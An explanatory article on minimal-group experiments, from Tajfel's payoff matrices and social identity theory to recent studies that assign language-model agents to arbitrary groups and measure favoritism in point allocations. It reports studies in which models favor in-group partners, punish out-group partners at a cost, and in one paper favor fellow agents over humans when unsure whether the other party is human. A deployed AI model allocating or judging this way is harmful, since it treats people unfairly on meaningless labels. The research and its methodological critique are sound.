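# Minimal-group experiments on language-model agents

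## What is a minimal-group experiment, and how is one run on a language model?

A minimal-group experiment is a social psychology procedure that tests how little it takes to make people favor their own group. The experimenter sorts participants into two groups on a trivial or random basis, tells each participant which group they are in, and then asks everyone to divide money or points among the others. Members of a group have no shared history, no common interest and no contact with one another. Henri Tajfel of the University of Bristol introduced the procedure around 1970. Participants usually try to be fair but still give somewhat more to their own group (the in-group) than to the other one (the out-group).

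Since 2023, researchers have run versions of this experiment on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which produce text in reply to a text prompt. The participant is a language-model agent, which is a language model prompted to act as a participant, sometimes with a record of earlier rounds in its prompt. The prompt might assign the agent to the Blue team and ask it to divide ten points between a Blue player and a Gold player. These experiments are partly of practical interest because researchers now use populations of such agents to simulate markets, elections, online communities and organizations, as Yujiao Chen (2026) points out in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*. A population that takes sides over a meaningless label will distort the simulation.

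### Tajfel's experiments

An earlier Dutch experiment came close to the minimal-group design. In 1969 Rabbie and Horwitz divided schoolchildren who did not know each other into "green" and "blue" groups of four, supposedly for administrative reasons. For some of the children, a coin toss decided which group would receive new transistor radios. According to Brown's *Prejudice* (2011), these children then rated their own group's members more favorably, while those who shared only a color appeared to show no bias. Rabbie and Horwitz concluded that a label alone was not enough to produce bias, but they later abandoned that conclusion because a larger control group did show a statistically significant difference.

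In *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (1971), Tajfel, Billig and colleagues moved from ratings to money. They wanted real rewards and penalties, and a situation in which neither self-interest nor existing hostility could account for discrimination. The participants, aged 14 and 15, thought they were in a study of something else, and the first task supplied a pretext for sorting them into groups. In one version, they guessed how many dots had flashed on a screen, and the experimenters told each of them privately that he was an "overestimator" or an "underestimator". In the other, they said which of two abstract paintings they preferred, and learned that they belonged to the Klee group or the Kandinsky group, named after the painters. The experimenters actually assigned the groups at random, as Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas explain in *Minimal Group Effect*.

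Each participant then worked alone through a booklet of payoff matrices, tables in which each column listed a different pair of payments to two other participants. The participant chose one column from each matrix. The booklet identified the recipients only by code number and group, such as member 74 of the Klee group and member 44 of the Kandinsky group.

The design removed several ordinary reasons for favoring someone. Nobody knew who else was in which group, so a boy could not be rewarding his friends. No boy allocated anything to himself, and what he gave his group did not come back to him, so greed could not explain his choices. In the first experiments, however, a boy who believed that his group shared his taste in painting could have been rewarding people who resembled him. Billig and Tajfel removed this possibility in 1973 by telling participants that the sorting was random, and the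 favoritism remained. *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (Tajfel and Turner, 1979) reports that in the 1973 study, openly random groups produced more discrimination than similarity between individuals who were not divided into groups.

Tajfel had already described the result for general readers in *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination* (1970). Its opening lines state the claim in its strongest form, that dividing people into groups is apparently enough to cause discrimination, even without social conflict or a history of hostility.

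### What one matrix can show

A well-built matrix sets different motives against each other, so the method can show more than that people play favorites. Brown reprints one such matrix with thirteen columns. For a member of the Kandinsky group, the columns run from 7 points for the Kandinsky recipient and 1 for the Klee recipient to 19 and 25. With each step, the in-group recipient gains one point and the out-group recipient gains two. If the in-group recipient gets *x* points, the out-group recipient gets 2*x* − 13, the total is 3*x* − 13, and the in-group recipient's lead is 13 − *x*. Giving the in-group recipient more points therefore shrinks that lead, and above 13 points the out-group recipient is ahead.

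| Column (in-group / out-group) | Total | In-group lead | Motive it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 / 1 | 8 | +6 | Largest lead over the out-group |
| 8 / 3 | 11 | +5 | A large lead at a slightly lower price |
| 12 / 11 | 23 | +1 | A narrow lead |
| 13 / 13 | 26 | 0 | Equality |
| 19 / 25 | 44 | −6 | Most for the in-group recipient, and most for both together |

Someone who wants the most for his own group should choose the option that gives 19 points to a member of his group and 25 to the other recipient, and so should someone who wants to get as much money as possible from the experimenter. Someone who wants to be fair chooses 13 points for each. Only someone who cares about being ahead has a reason to give his own group's member fewer than 13. Choosing 12 and 11 instead of 19 and 25 gives that member seven fewer points and the other recipient fourteen fewer, in exchange for a lead of one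 point.

The average choice fell between 13/13 and 12/11. As Brown stresses, the in-group recipient therefore got six or seven points less than the maximum, but more than the out-group recipient. Most of that sacrifice is not evidence of rivalry, because a participant who ignored the groups and wanted equal payments would have chosen 13/13 and given up six of the same points. Only group membership can explain the rest, which is a fraction of one column. Textbook accounts tend to illustrate the finding with a starker choice. In Lumen Learning's course text, a boy gives 8 points to his own side and 3 to the other when he could have given each 13. The matrix allows that choice, but the average participant stayed much closer to equality.

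The in-group's lead was wider when a larger lead did not mean a smaller payment for the in-group. In a second matrix in Brown, the two payments always add up to 23, ranging from 18/5 to 5/18, so each extra point for one recipient is a point less for the other. The average choice was between 14/9 and 13/10, a lead of three to five points.

To tell the motives apart more reliably, the experimenters showed each matrix at least twice, the second time with the two recipients' group memberships swapped. In the swapped version of the first matrix, the in-group recipient gets the row that runs up to 25, and one column, 25/19, gives the highest in-group profit, the highest joint profit and the largest in-group lead. A participant who follows equality, joint profit or in-group profit picks the same column in both versions. One who wants the largest lead picks opposite ends of the matrix, so the distance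 between a participant's two choices shows how strongly they want the in-group to be ahead.

Tajfel and Turner reviewed several experiments of this kind and concluded that the size of the difference between the groups mattered more to participants than their own group's absolute gain, though fairness was also a strong influence. They also reported that participants chose columns close to the highest joint payment when both recipients belonged to the in-group, but further from it when both belonged to the out-group, even though generosity would have taken nothing from any in-group member.

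### How large the effect is in people

Brown counts more than twenty replications in several countries, so there is little doubt that the effect exists. Researchers usually express its size as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the individual decisions. In pooled research on cooperation, where people can give something up to benefit someone else, the difference between how they treat in-group and out-group members is *d* = 0.32, which by convention is small to medium. If the decisions follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen decision toward an in-group member is more generous than one toward an out-group member about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if people were indifferent to groups. The pooled estimate covers research on intergroup discrimination in cooperation as a whole, so it is only a rough guide to the effect of a meaningless label.

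Economists have also taken up the method. Yan Chen and Sherry Xin Li (2009) used it in economic games, where the person deciding also gains or loses by the decision. Meerkamp (2021), in *The effect of minimal-induced group identity on collaborative behavior*, starts from two meta-analyses of discrimination between such groups, by Balliet and colleagues (2014) and Lane and colleagues (2016), and re-analyzes 49 of the 77 studies in the second. Four games recur in this work. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum with another who has no say. In the ultimatum game, the second player can refuse the offer, and then neither gets anything. In the trust game, the first player sends money, which is increased before it reaches the second player, who decides how much to send back. In the public good game, everyone can pay into a common fund, which the experimenter enlarges and shares out equally.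 Several of the experiments on language models are based on games like these instead of Tajfel's booklets.

Tajfel's participants made costless allocations, in which the decider divides money or points between two other people and keeps none. The economic version uses costly allocations, in which the decider could keep every point they give away, so favoring someone means giving up points. Turner ran an early costly version on people, in which each participant divided points or money between himself and one anonymous other. Tajfel and Turner report that participants kept relatively less for themselves when the other person belonged to the in-group. At least in that experiment, a minimal label influenced people even against their own interest.

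The strength of in-group favoritism varies with the conditions. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues summarize a meta-analysis by Pechar and Kranton (2017) that found two fairly dependable influences. The first is the group's salience, which increases discrimination when the experimenter presents membership as chosen instead of random, or gives the members a common fate. The second is the norm the experimenter brings to mind. Reminders of loyalty or competition strengthen the favoritism, and reminders of equality weaken it. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues also describe a study of 20 countries by Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025), which found favoritism of varying strength in every country, and a comparison in which American participants showed more of it than Japanese participants.

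Even the number of groups may affect whether people favor their own. Hartstone and Augoustinos (1995), in *The minimal group paradigm*, sorted participants into three groups, where nearly all earlier studies had used two, and found no significant bias toward the in-group. Though only a single experiment, it is a reason to doubt that just any label will produce bias. A claim that a language model behaves "like people" in a minimal-group experiment therefore needs to specify which people and which version of the task.

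### Social identity theory

Tajfel and Turner proposed the best-known explanation of these results. They define social identity as the part of a person's self-image that comes from the categories they see themselves as belonging to. People want to think well of themselves, and the groups they belong to have good or bad reputations. Since there is no absolute scale for a group's worth, people judge it by comparison with other groups, so they try to make their own group come out ahead on whatever comparison is available. Money was the only comparison available in Tajfel's booklets, which is why, on this account, participants gave up a larger absolute gain for a smaller one that put their group ahead.

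The theory requires that a person has taken the group membership into their self-concept; being defined as a member by others is not enough. Hornsey (2008), in *Social identity theory*, finds it paradoxical that a theory so concerned with social context grew out of an experiment that removes that context. Other researchers explain the same choices differently, suggesting that participants expect in-group members to return favors or guess what the experimenter wants.

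### The version for language models

To run the experiment on a language model, the experimenter writes a prompt that assigns the agent to a group, lists the possible recipients with their group labels, states the rules of the allocation and asks for an answer in a fixed format. A program then extracts the numbers from the reply. Because the prompt can assign the group directly, the agent does not need to estimate dots or choose between paintings first.

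Chen's preprint is a useful example of the procedure because it varies the label and the history separately. It has a single author, and fifteen of its eighteen models are from OpenAI (the other three are Anthropic's Claude models). Chen's basic unit is a "society" of eight agents in two groups with names such as Blue and Gold or Circle and Square. The agents are identified only by handles, A1 to A8, which serve the same purpose as Tajfel's code numbers. Chen reshuffles the group names for every new society. This precaution matters more with a language model than with schoolboys, because a model has learned from text in which "gold" appears in more favorable contexts than many other words, and a preference for a word could be mistaken for a preference for a group.

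Each society first plays ten rounds. In each round, every agent divides ten points between one peer from its own group and one from the other, and the program records the outcome in the logs of the agents involved. A typical entry begins "R3: A7 (Blue team) gave you (Gold team) 4 of 10". By the end, an agent has about thirty such entries, covering what it gave, what it received, from whom, and everyone's group. Chen then gives every agent a series of single decisions and compares those decisions to get the results.

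Each of these decisions is a separate call to the model, and nothing carries over from one call to the next. The prompt must therefore include any information the agent is to have about its group, its peers and its own past, so a "history" in these experiments is just text in the prompt. A person on page twelve of Tajfel's booklet, by contrast, remembers the first eleven pages and may want to stay consistent with them.

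The experimenter can therefore test the same agent with different histories, which Tajfel could not do with schoolboys. The agent can face the same two recipients with the log, without it, or with only the group labels deleted from it, and no decision can affect another. The experimenter can also write the log instead of letting the agents produce it. Chen can show an agent ten rounds in which each group favored its own members, or ten in which everyone split evenly, and compare the agent's decisions.

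Tajfel's participants allocated real money, but nobody pays out the points in a prompt, either to the agent or to its peers, and the peers in a single decision may be only names in a list. Costless and costly allocation therefore differ only in their instructions. Chen's costless prompt includes the words "you receive nothing either way", while the costly one adds an option to keep some of the points. "Costly" means only that, under the rules in the prompt, the agent does not keep the points it gives away. These experiments do not settle whether a language model minds forgoing them.

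### Why a thousand calls are not a thousand people

Sending the same prompt to a language model a thousand times is most like asking one person the same question a thousand times and erasing their memory of each answer before the next. The model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text, and the program running it draws one of them, so replies can differ from call to call. But every draw comes from the same model with the same prompt, so a thousand replies are not equivalent to answers from a thousand participants.

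In a sample of people, each participant has their own tendency, and the average estimates the tendency of a population. A thousand calls to one model with the same prompt only estimate the average allocation that model makes under that prompt. More calls make the estimate more precise, with the error shrinking inversely with the square root of their number, but they don't show how another model would respond, or how the same model would respond if the prompt said "team" instead of "group". A very small *p*-value from a very large number of calls can therefore support a claim about one model and one prompt without supporting any claim about language models in general.

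Sometimes a model's replies hardly vary. In Chen's live societies, OpenAI's gpt-6-astra split the points five and five in 590 of 592 replies. The same result from nearly 600 people would be a remarkable finding about people, but these replies all came from one model, and the first few dozen would have established its behavior almost as well.

Agents in the same society also share a history. If the first rounds happen to go badly, all eight agents have the consequences in their logs, and their later decisions resemble each other for that reason. The standard statistical correction for such clusters counts *n* decisions as about *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones, where *m* is the number of decisions in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between decisions in the same cluster. With eight societies of eight agents and one decision per agent, the 64 decisions count as about 14 independent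 ones if the correlation is 0.5, and as eight if it is 1.

Chen cautiously reduces every comparison to one value per society, with four to eight societies for each model and condition. For claims about models in general, Chen treats the fifteen OpenAI models as the units. This is much better than counting the 3.3 million calls, but models from one company probably share a good deal of training data and method, so even fifteen overstates the number of independent units.

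### Scoring an allocation

Researchers can score these allocations in three ways. For a Tajfel matrix, the score can be the column chosen or its distance from the fair column. This preserves the competition between motives that the matrix was built for. But scores depend on the particular matrix, because one column to the left of equality means a one-point lead in the table above and could mean something else in another.

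If the agent divides a pool of points freely, the simplest measure is a favoritism score, the number of points given to the in-group recipient minus the number given to the out-group recipient. If an agent with ten points gives 7 to the in-group recipient, gives 1 to the out-group recipient and keeps 2, its score is 7 − 1 = 6. With a pool of ten, the score can range from −10 (everything to the out-group recipient) to +10 (everything to the in-group recipient), and zero means equal treatment.

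Dividing the difference by the pool makes tasks of different sizes comparable. The agent in the example scores 6/10, or 0.6. On the same scale, a Kandinsky boy who chose 12/11 would score 1/23, about 0.04, and the average choice in the matrix with the constant total of 23 scores between 0.13 and 0.22. Papers need to state the denominator, because one can also divide by the points given away. The agent gave away eight, so it scores 0.75 by that measure, and an agent that kept nine points and gave its last one to the in-group would score the maximum of 1.

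None of these numbers describes an allocation completely. An agent scores 6 whether it gives out 7 and 1 and keeps 2, gives out 8 and 2 and keeps nothing, or gives out 6 and 0 and keeps 4. It scores zero if it splits the whole pool evenly or keeps everything. When agents can keep part of the pool, it therefore helps to know how much they kept as well as how they divided the rest.

For language models, it is safer to report favoritism in raw points than as Cohen's *d*, the usual measure of the effect in humans. Cohen's *d* divides by the spread of individual decisions, which may be almost zero across repeated calls to one model. A model that gave 6 points to its own group and 4 to the other on every call would have a modest favoritism score of 2 but an infinite *d*.

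A single favoritism score is not enough to identify the source of the favoritism, so Chen compares scores from matched conditions that differ in only one respect. The label effect, which Chen calls the "cue effect", is an agent's score when the prompt shows group labels minus its score when the labels are hidden, with no history in either condition. The history effect is the score with a record of earlier rounds minus the score without it, with labels visible in both conditions. The invented agent from above might produce the following scores in the three conditions these definitions require.

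| History in the prompt | Group labels | To in-group | To out-group | Kept | Favoritism score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hidden | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| None | Shown | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Ten rounds | Shown | 7 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

The label effect is 2 − 0 = 2 and the history effect is 6 − 2 = 4. The subtraction also removes any bias that adds equally to both scores in a pair. For example, if a model tends to give more to the recipient listed first in the prompt, that bias cancels out as long as the order stays the same.

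Subtraction does not correct for the scale's upper limit. If the label alone had already brought this agent's score to 9 out of 10, ten rounds of history could have added at most one point, however strongly they influenced the model. A small history effect may therefore mean that the history had little influence on the agent, or that the score was already too close to the maximum to rise much.

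## Do agents favor a group they were assigned to arbitrarily?

In the first studies to assign language models to arbitrary groups, at least some models favored their own group. These studies test the label's effect more directly than a society with ten rounds of play does, because the agent chooses among fixed payoffs for recipients it has never dealt with. One team had models play short economic games with a single partner, and another gave agents payoff matrices like Tajfel's.

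### GPT-4 and a partner from its own group

In *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, Leng and Yuan (2023) tested GPT-4 on games from Charness and Rabin's (2002) experiment on people, to which Yan Chen and Li (2009) had added groups. GPT-4 plays person B and chooses between two options, each of which sets a payoff for itself and a payoff for person A. Five of the games are dictator games, in which person A has no say. The prompt either omits groups or places A in GPT-4's own group or the other group.

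The table lists the five dictator games and how often GPT-4 chose the generous option, meaning the one that pays A more.

| Less generous option (A / B) | Generous option (A / B) | Cost to B | No groups | In-group partner | Out-group partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 / 400 | 750 / 400 | 0 | 87% | 80% | 0% |
| 400 / 400 | 750 / 375 | 25 | 7% | 47% | 7% |
| 300 / 600 | 700 / 500 | 100 | 20% | 100% | 0% |
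| 200 / 700 | 600 / 600 | 100 | 80% | 100% | 60% |
| 0 / 800 | 400 / 400 | 400 | 87% | 93% | 53% |

In the first game, GPT-4 earns 400 points whichever option it chooses, but one option gives its partner, player A, an extra 350. GPT-4 chose that option in 80% of replies when the partner was in-group and never when the partner was out-group. In the other four games, its choice also affected its own payoff, and an in-group partner still did better than an out-group partner in every game.

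Averaged over the five games, GPT-4 made the generous choice in 84% of replies for an in-group partner, 56% when the prompt mentioned no groups, and 24% for an out-group partner. Compared with the no-group prompt, having an in-group partner raised the rate by 28 percentage points, and having an out-group partner lowered it by a similar amount, 32 points. Comparing only in-group and out-group partners would not have shown how much each effect contributed to the gap.

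The partner's group mattered most when the generous option would have left the partner with more than GPT-4. This was the case in the first three games, where GPT-4 usually chose that option for an in-group partner but almost never for an out-group partner. In the last two games, the generous option makes the payoffs equal, and GPT-4 chose it for an out-group partner more than half the time. This resembles the concern people showed for their in-group's lead in Tajfel's matrix experiments, although here the lead is the agent's own.

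Leng and Yuan also fitted a formula from Charness and Rabin to the model's choices. Person B values an option at

*u* = *w*·π<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *w*)·π<sub>B</sub>,

where π<sub>A</sub> and π<sub>B</sub> are the two payoffs and *w* is the weight that B puts on A's payoff. The weight may differ according to whether B is ahead or behind. When GPT-4 was ahead, the estimate was 0.601 for an in-group partner, 0.370 without groups and 0.327 for an out-group partner.

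A player with weight *w* gives up one point whenever the partner gains more than (1 − *w*)/*w* points. On these estimates, GPT-4 would give up a point if an in-group partner gained more than 0.7 points or an out-group partner gained more than 2.1. The same calculation for Yan Chen and Li's human participants gives thresholds of 1.1 and 2.1. GPT-4 was therefore about as generous as people were to the out-group and considerably more generous to the in-group.

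When GPT-4 was behind, the weights were negative, meaning it counted a gain for its partner as a loss. Leng and Yuan call this envy. GPT-4's envy was small toward an in-group partner (−0.051) and about four times as large toward an out-group partner (−0.218). People also showed more envy toward the out-group.

### Punishing the out-group at a price

In another seventeen games, person A could have settled the outcome but left the choice to B. Leng and Yuan used these games to test whether GPT-4 rewards good intentions and punishes bad ones, and whether this depends on the partner's group.

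In three of the games, A passes up an outcome that would have given each player 750 points. GPT-4 then chooses between 800 points for A with 200 for itself, and nothing for A with 50, 100 or 150 for itself. Without groups, or with an in-group partner, GPT-4 took the 200 points every time. With an out-group partner, it left A with nothing in 47% to 67% of replies, even though this reduced its own points.

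The size of the effect varied much more than its direction. Leng and Yuan repeated the choice from the first dictator game, in which GPT-4, as player B, gives A either 400 or 750 points and gets 400 itself either way, after A had made a choice of its own. When an in-group A had turned down 750 points for itself that would have left B with nothing, GPT-4 gave it the extra 350 points in only 13% of replies. When an in-group A had turned down an outcome that would have paid both players 550, which Leng and Yuan count as misbehavior, GPT-4 gave the extra points more often, in 60% of replies.

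Leng and Yuan noticed that a good intention could make GPT-4 less charitable, and they suspected that the model was poor at reasoning about intentions. In the versions with a prior kindness or offense, the out-group partner got the extra points in 0% and 7% of replies, so the in-group was still ahead. But its advantage on the same pair of payoffs was 80 percentage points with no history, 13 after a kindness and 53 after an offense. Every percentage in their results is a multiple of one-fifteenth, which suggests that they collected only fifteen replies for each game and condition. The direction of the effect in GPT-4 looks secure, but its size is uncertain.

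### Eight models and four kinds of group

The October 2024 revision of the paper adds a larger experiment on eight models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, four versions of LLaMA, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. The model still plays person B and chooses between two options, but a grid of payoffs replaces the handful of games. Each of the four payoffs can be 0, 200, 400 or 600 points, which gives 256 combinations. Leng and Yuan dropped the 16 in which both options are identical, leaving 240 games. Each model played every game five times with an in-group partner and five times with an out-group partner, under each of four ways of forming the groups, for a total of 9,600 choices.

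The grid determines how often the model's own payoff was at stake:

| What the two options do | Number of games |
|---|---|
| Same payoff for the model, different payoffs for the partner | 48 |
| Different payoffs for the model, same payoff for the partner | 48 |
| One option is better for both | 72 |
| One option is better for the model, the other for the partner | 72 |

The model's choice affected its own payoff in 192 of the 240 games, but its interest conflicted with its partner's in only 72 (30% of all games). In 48 games, the model could be generous without reducing its own payoff. These are the closest to Tajfel's task, in which generosity also cost participants nothing, but the model is still one of the two players being paid. Leng and Yuan analyzed all the games together.

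The regression separates four motives: self-interest, competition, dislike of unequal payoffs, and concern for social welfare (the welfare of both players together). A model that chose only to maximize its own payoff would score 1 on self-interest. With an in-group partner, the weight on social welfare rose by 0.19 in GPT-4 and by 0.40 in LLaMA 3-70B, while self-interest fell sharply in both. LLaMA 2-70B and LLaMA 3-8B shifted slightly in the same direction. The remaining models showed no substantial effect.

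GPT-4 and LLaMA 3-70B were the two strongest models in the set, and Leng and Yuan conclude that stronger models respond more to group identity. The evidence for this trend is weak, because Mixtral 8x7B, the more capable of the two Mistral AI models, does not fit it, and models from three companies differ in many ways besides capability. The trend also did not simply continue, since gpt-6-astra, a far more capable model, split points evenly in almost every reply in Chen's societies. The finding is best read as applying only to models from 2023 and 2024.

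How arbitrary the groups were is a further question. Leng and Yuan formed them in four ways:

- The agent drew an envelope containing a Maize or a Blue slip.
- The agent had stated a preference for paintings by Klee or by Kandinsky.
- The partner came from the same school as the agent, or from a different one.
- The partner came from the same hometown as the agent, or from a different one.

Groups based on a shared school or hometown are not minimal, because those are real ties. The prompt presents the painter groups as a result of genuine taste, so agents might favor their own group because its members seem similar to them, an ambiguity that Billig and Tajfel removed in 1973. Only the envelope method avoids this problem, because it assigns groups at random. The estimates of 0.19 and 0.40 combine all four methods, so they measure the effect of shared identity in general. The effect of random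 assignment alone could be smaller.

### What the models wrote before choosing

The prompts asked each model to reason step by step before answering, and Leng and Yuan classified the considerations in that reasoning. In the group games, models were 6 to 19 percentage points more likely to make a choice that helped the partner when their reasoning mentioned cooperation with the in-group, and 4 to 21 points less likely when it mentioned competition with the out-group.

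In one example, GPT-4 played a game 200 times with an in-group partner. The model could take 800 points and leave the partner 400, or take 600 and give the partner 800. All six replies on a branch of its reasoning that mentioned in-group cooperation made the generous choice, while all five on a branch that ended with self-interest made the selfish one.

Leng and Yuan treat these links as causal because the prompt stays the same and the reasoning varies only by chance. A sentence about the in-group might make the generous answer more likely, since the model bases each word on the words before it. But an earlier sentence could have led to both the sentence about the in-group and the generous answer. The classification does show that the models often wrote about the group before choosing, but not whether they did so out of a standing preference or because the prompt had just mentioned the group.

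The same researchers also gave GPT-4, LLaMA 3-70B and Mixtral 8x7B some workplace decisions. In one, the model acts for a team leader who must share a $1,000 bonus with a colleague who contributed equally. A shared affiliation between the two made no significant difference to how much any of the models gave, including GPT-4 and LLaMA 3-70B, which had favored in-group partners most in the abstract games. Because both people contributed equally, an even split is the obvious fair answer, which may have left little room for affiliation to affect the decision.

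In a customer service version, by contrast, GPT-4 offered more free hours after a service failure to customers with a tie to the company. But some of those ties gave the company a business reason to be generous. One customer, for example, regularly recommended new employees to it. Favoring such a customer need not involve group loyalty.

### Tajfel's matrices with 64 agents

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, followed the original procedure more closely. They created 64 agents in two groups and had them allocate points between two recipients by choosing one column from a matrix with two rows and thirteen columns. Lower-numbered columns gave more points to the recipient in the first row and fewer to the one in the second.

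The matrices come in three families that differ in how much the out-group recipient loses for each point the in-group recipient gains. The table shows the effects of a one-point gain for the in-group recipient.

| Matrix family | In-group recipient | Out-group recipient | Total | In-group lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-penalty | +1 | −2 | −1 | +3 |
| Equal-penalty | +1 | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| Half-penalty | +1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 |

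Brown's matrix with the constant total of 23 follows the equal-penalty rule. Using all three families of matrix helps distinguish favoritism from a preference for the largest total payment. An agent with that preference would choose columns that pay the in-group less in a double-penalty matrix and more in a half-penalty matrix, and would have no reason to prefer any column in an equal-penalty matrix. An agent that favors its group would choose columns that pay the in-group more in all three.

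Wang and colleagues' matrices are less useful for separating the motives that interested Tajfel. They put the largest in-group payment and the largest in-group lead at the same end, whereas Brown's first matrix puts them at opposite ends. The in-group's gain is also always the out-group's loss, so although Wang and colleagues write of both favoritism and "outgroup derogation", their matrices cannot measure the two separately.

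### The within-group baselines

A language model might prefer low column numbers for reasons unrelated to groups. It might favor the recipient or option listed first, or tend toward the middle of any scale. Wang and colleagues therefore gave agents the same matrices with both recipients from the in-group, and again with both from the out-group. Group loyalty gives no reason to prefer either recipient in these cases, so the choices reveal the agent's other habits.

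Suppose that an agent picks column 6 on average when both recipients belong to its own group, column 6 again when both belong to the other group, and column 4 when the first recipient is in-group and the second out-group. Measured from the fair middle, column 7, the agent has moved three columns toward its group. But one of those columns is there without any difference in group membership, and only the remaining two are favoritism. (The numbers are invented.)

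Agents chose lower columns when one recipient came from each group than they did in the within-group baselines, and the difference was statistically significant in all three matrix families. This is the best evidence in these early studies for favoritism in a task like Tajfel's. A preference for the first row cannot explain the difference, because the baselines also have a first row. A preference for the largest total cannot explain it either, because the shift was in the same direction in all three families.

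The statistics still warrant some caution because Wang and colleagues mark results as significant starting at *p* = 0.1, while most psychologists would require 0.05. The 64 agents are also not independent participants if one model produced all the answers.

### When the other group is human

In a second version of the experiment, Wang and colleagues told the agents that everyone in the other group was human. The shift toward the in-group disappeared in all three matrix families. Choices between an agent and a human clustered around the middle columns, close to the within-group baselines, and the differences were no longer statistically significant.

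Wang and colleagues propose separate mechanisms for the favoritism and the even treatment of humans. They think the favoritism is an intrinsic tendency that models absorb from the record of human social life in their training data, and that it is hard to eliminate because nobody put it there explicitly. They attribute the even treatment to a norm that the model applies when it recognizes a human. They consider this norm fragile because agents again favored their own group over humans when unsure whether the other party was human.

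If this account is right, testing agents on human recipients could make their treatment of one another look better than it is. The results give some support to the second half of the account, because the agents chose differently depending on who they believed was on the other side. The experiment does not establish the first half. Favoritism that vanishes when the prompt describes the other group differently is plainly not hard to remove in that setting, whatever its origin. The experiment also did not vary the training data, so it cannot show where the tendency came from.

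In the second version, an agent might also treat the two groups equally because two biases cancel out. It may still favor its own group but also favor humans because its developers trained it to serve them. If these biases are about equally strong, the agent picks the middle column, as an impartial agent would. The within-group baselines would not show this, because each pairs two recipients of the same kind.

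An experiment could separate these explanations by putting a human in each group, so that a preference for humans could not favor either recipient. If the favoritism returned, the balance between two tendencies would be the better explanation, and if it didn't, that would support a norm against discriminating between humans. "Human" and "agent" are also meaningful categories, so a comparison between them is no longer a minimal-group experiment, and any informative description of the out-group might have disrupted the original effect. A second experiment could test this by describing the out-group differently, for example as agents that all run on another company's model. So far, the result with human counterparts comes from this one paper.

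### What the experiments leave uncontrolled

Messi Lee, an independent researcher in Seoul, also answered yes in the title of a September 2026 preprint, *Toward a social psychology of AI: Language-model agents reproduce human-like minimal-group bias*. Two later preprints, *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) and *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), cite it. Lee's title doesn't specify which models were tested, on what task, or how strong the bias was, so it adds little to the evidence from the games and the matrices. Earlier in 2026, Lee's *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents* examined a different situation, in which agents interact over 500 turns.

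In both Leng and Yuan's games and Wang and colleagues' matrices, the prompt gives the agent very little to go on besides the payoffs and the groups. People usually assume that a detail mentioned in conversation is there for a reason, and a model trained on human text may respond as though the group matters because it appears in the prompt. Tajfel's participants could also have inferred that their groups mattered because they were told about them.

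Leng and Yuan's prompt tells the model that person A is in "your own" group or "the other" group, which already sorts the two into us and them, so the model doesn't have to infer this by comparing labels. A milder version would say that the agent drew a Blue slip and person A drew a Maize one, without using the word "group". If the model still showed favoritism, matching labels would be enough to produce it, whereas if the favoritism disappeared, the original wording was probably responsible for much of it.

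The role that the prompt gives the agent may also affect the result. Leng and Yuan ask the model to imagine that it is a participant in a laboratory experiment who will receive $5 for taking part and more depending on the decisions. A model that follows this instruction well might favor its group because it predicts that a human participant would. The result would then be a successful imitation of a person, and weak evidence of how the same model behaves as an agent when it isn't asked to play a human.

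A similar problem arises in Wang and colleagues' simulation, where each agent has a profile, a persistent text that sets its identity and role. Some roles imply group loyalty. For example, a model playing a student at a school was trained on many stories about rival classes and teams, and could favor its group because the character would. The within-group baselines do not remove this influence, because the role is the same in every condition but affects choices only when the recipients come from different groups. To isolate the effect of the label, the experimenter would have to run the same matrices with several roles and with no role.

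## Does the favoritism survive when giving costs the agent something?

Some of the favoritism survives in most of the models that show it. The main evidence comes from Chen's October 2026 preprint, which compares a costless version of a task with a costly one that differs only by adding an option, labeled SELF, that lets the agent keep points.

Chen ran both versions on all eighteen models, with eight societies for each. The label effect is the favoritism that visible labels add when agents have no history. On gpt-4.1-mini, it was 6.23 points out of 10 in the costless version (95% confidence interval 5.27 to 7.19) and 1.84 in the costly version (1.41 to 2.27). The table shows ten of the eighteen models.

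| Model | Label effect, costless | Label effect, costly |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 1.55 | 0.31 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 6.23 | 1.84 |
| gpt-4o | 3.80 | 1.81 |
| o3 | 4.46 | 1.27 |
| gpt-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 9.57 | 2.25 |
| gpt-6-astra | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 |

Twelve of the OpenAI models had a costless label effect above 3 points, and all twelve had a smaller one when they could keep points. Their median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2. But Claude Haiku 4.5 lost only a quarter of its label effect, and gpt-5.4 still favored its own group by more than 4 points, so Chen's claim that the effect "collapses on every model that shows it" is too strong.

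Chen's full table stars many of these values as statistically significant, but the stars can't mean that a value differs from zero. Claude Sonnet 5.5's costless label effect of 0.00 has three stars, and so does a history effect whose confidence interval runs from −0.86 to 1.69. The intervals in Chen's text are a better guide, although for the label effect they cover only gpt-4.1-mini.

### Models that ignore the label

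In the costless task, gpt-6-astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 showed no label effect. When they could keep points, the effect stayed within half a point of zero for all three. A bare label was not enough to make these models treat the two recipients differently, though something else in the prompt might be.

These are among the most capable models Chen tested, the opposite of what one would expect from Leng and Yuan's conclusion about stronger models. Chen's older OpenAI models roughly fit that conclusion. In the costless task, the label effect was 1.55 points on gpt-4.1-nano and 3.80 on gpt-4o, and it was twice as large on gpt-5.4 as on the smaller gpt-5.4-mini. Leng and Yuan may have seen the early part of a trend that later reversed.

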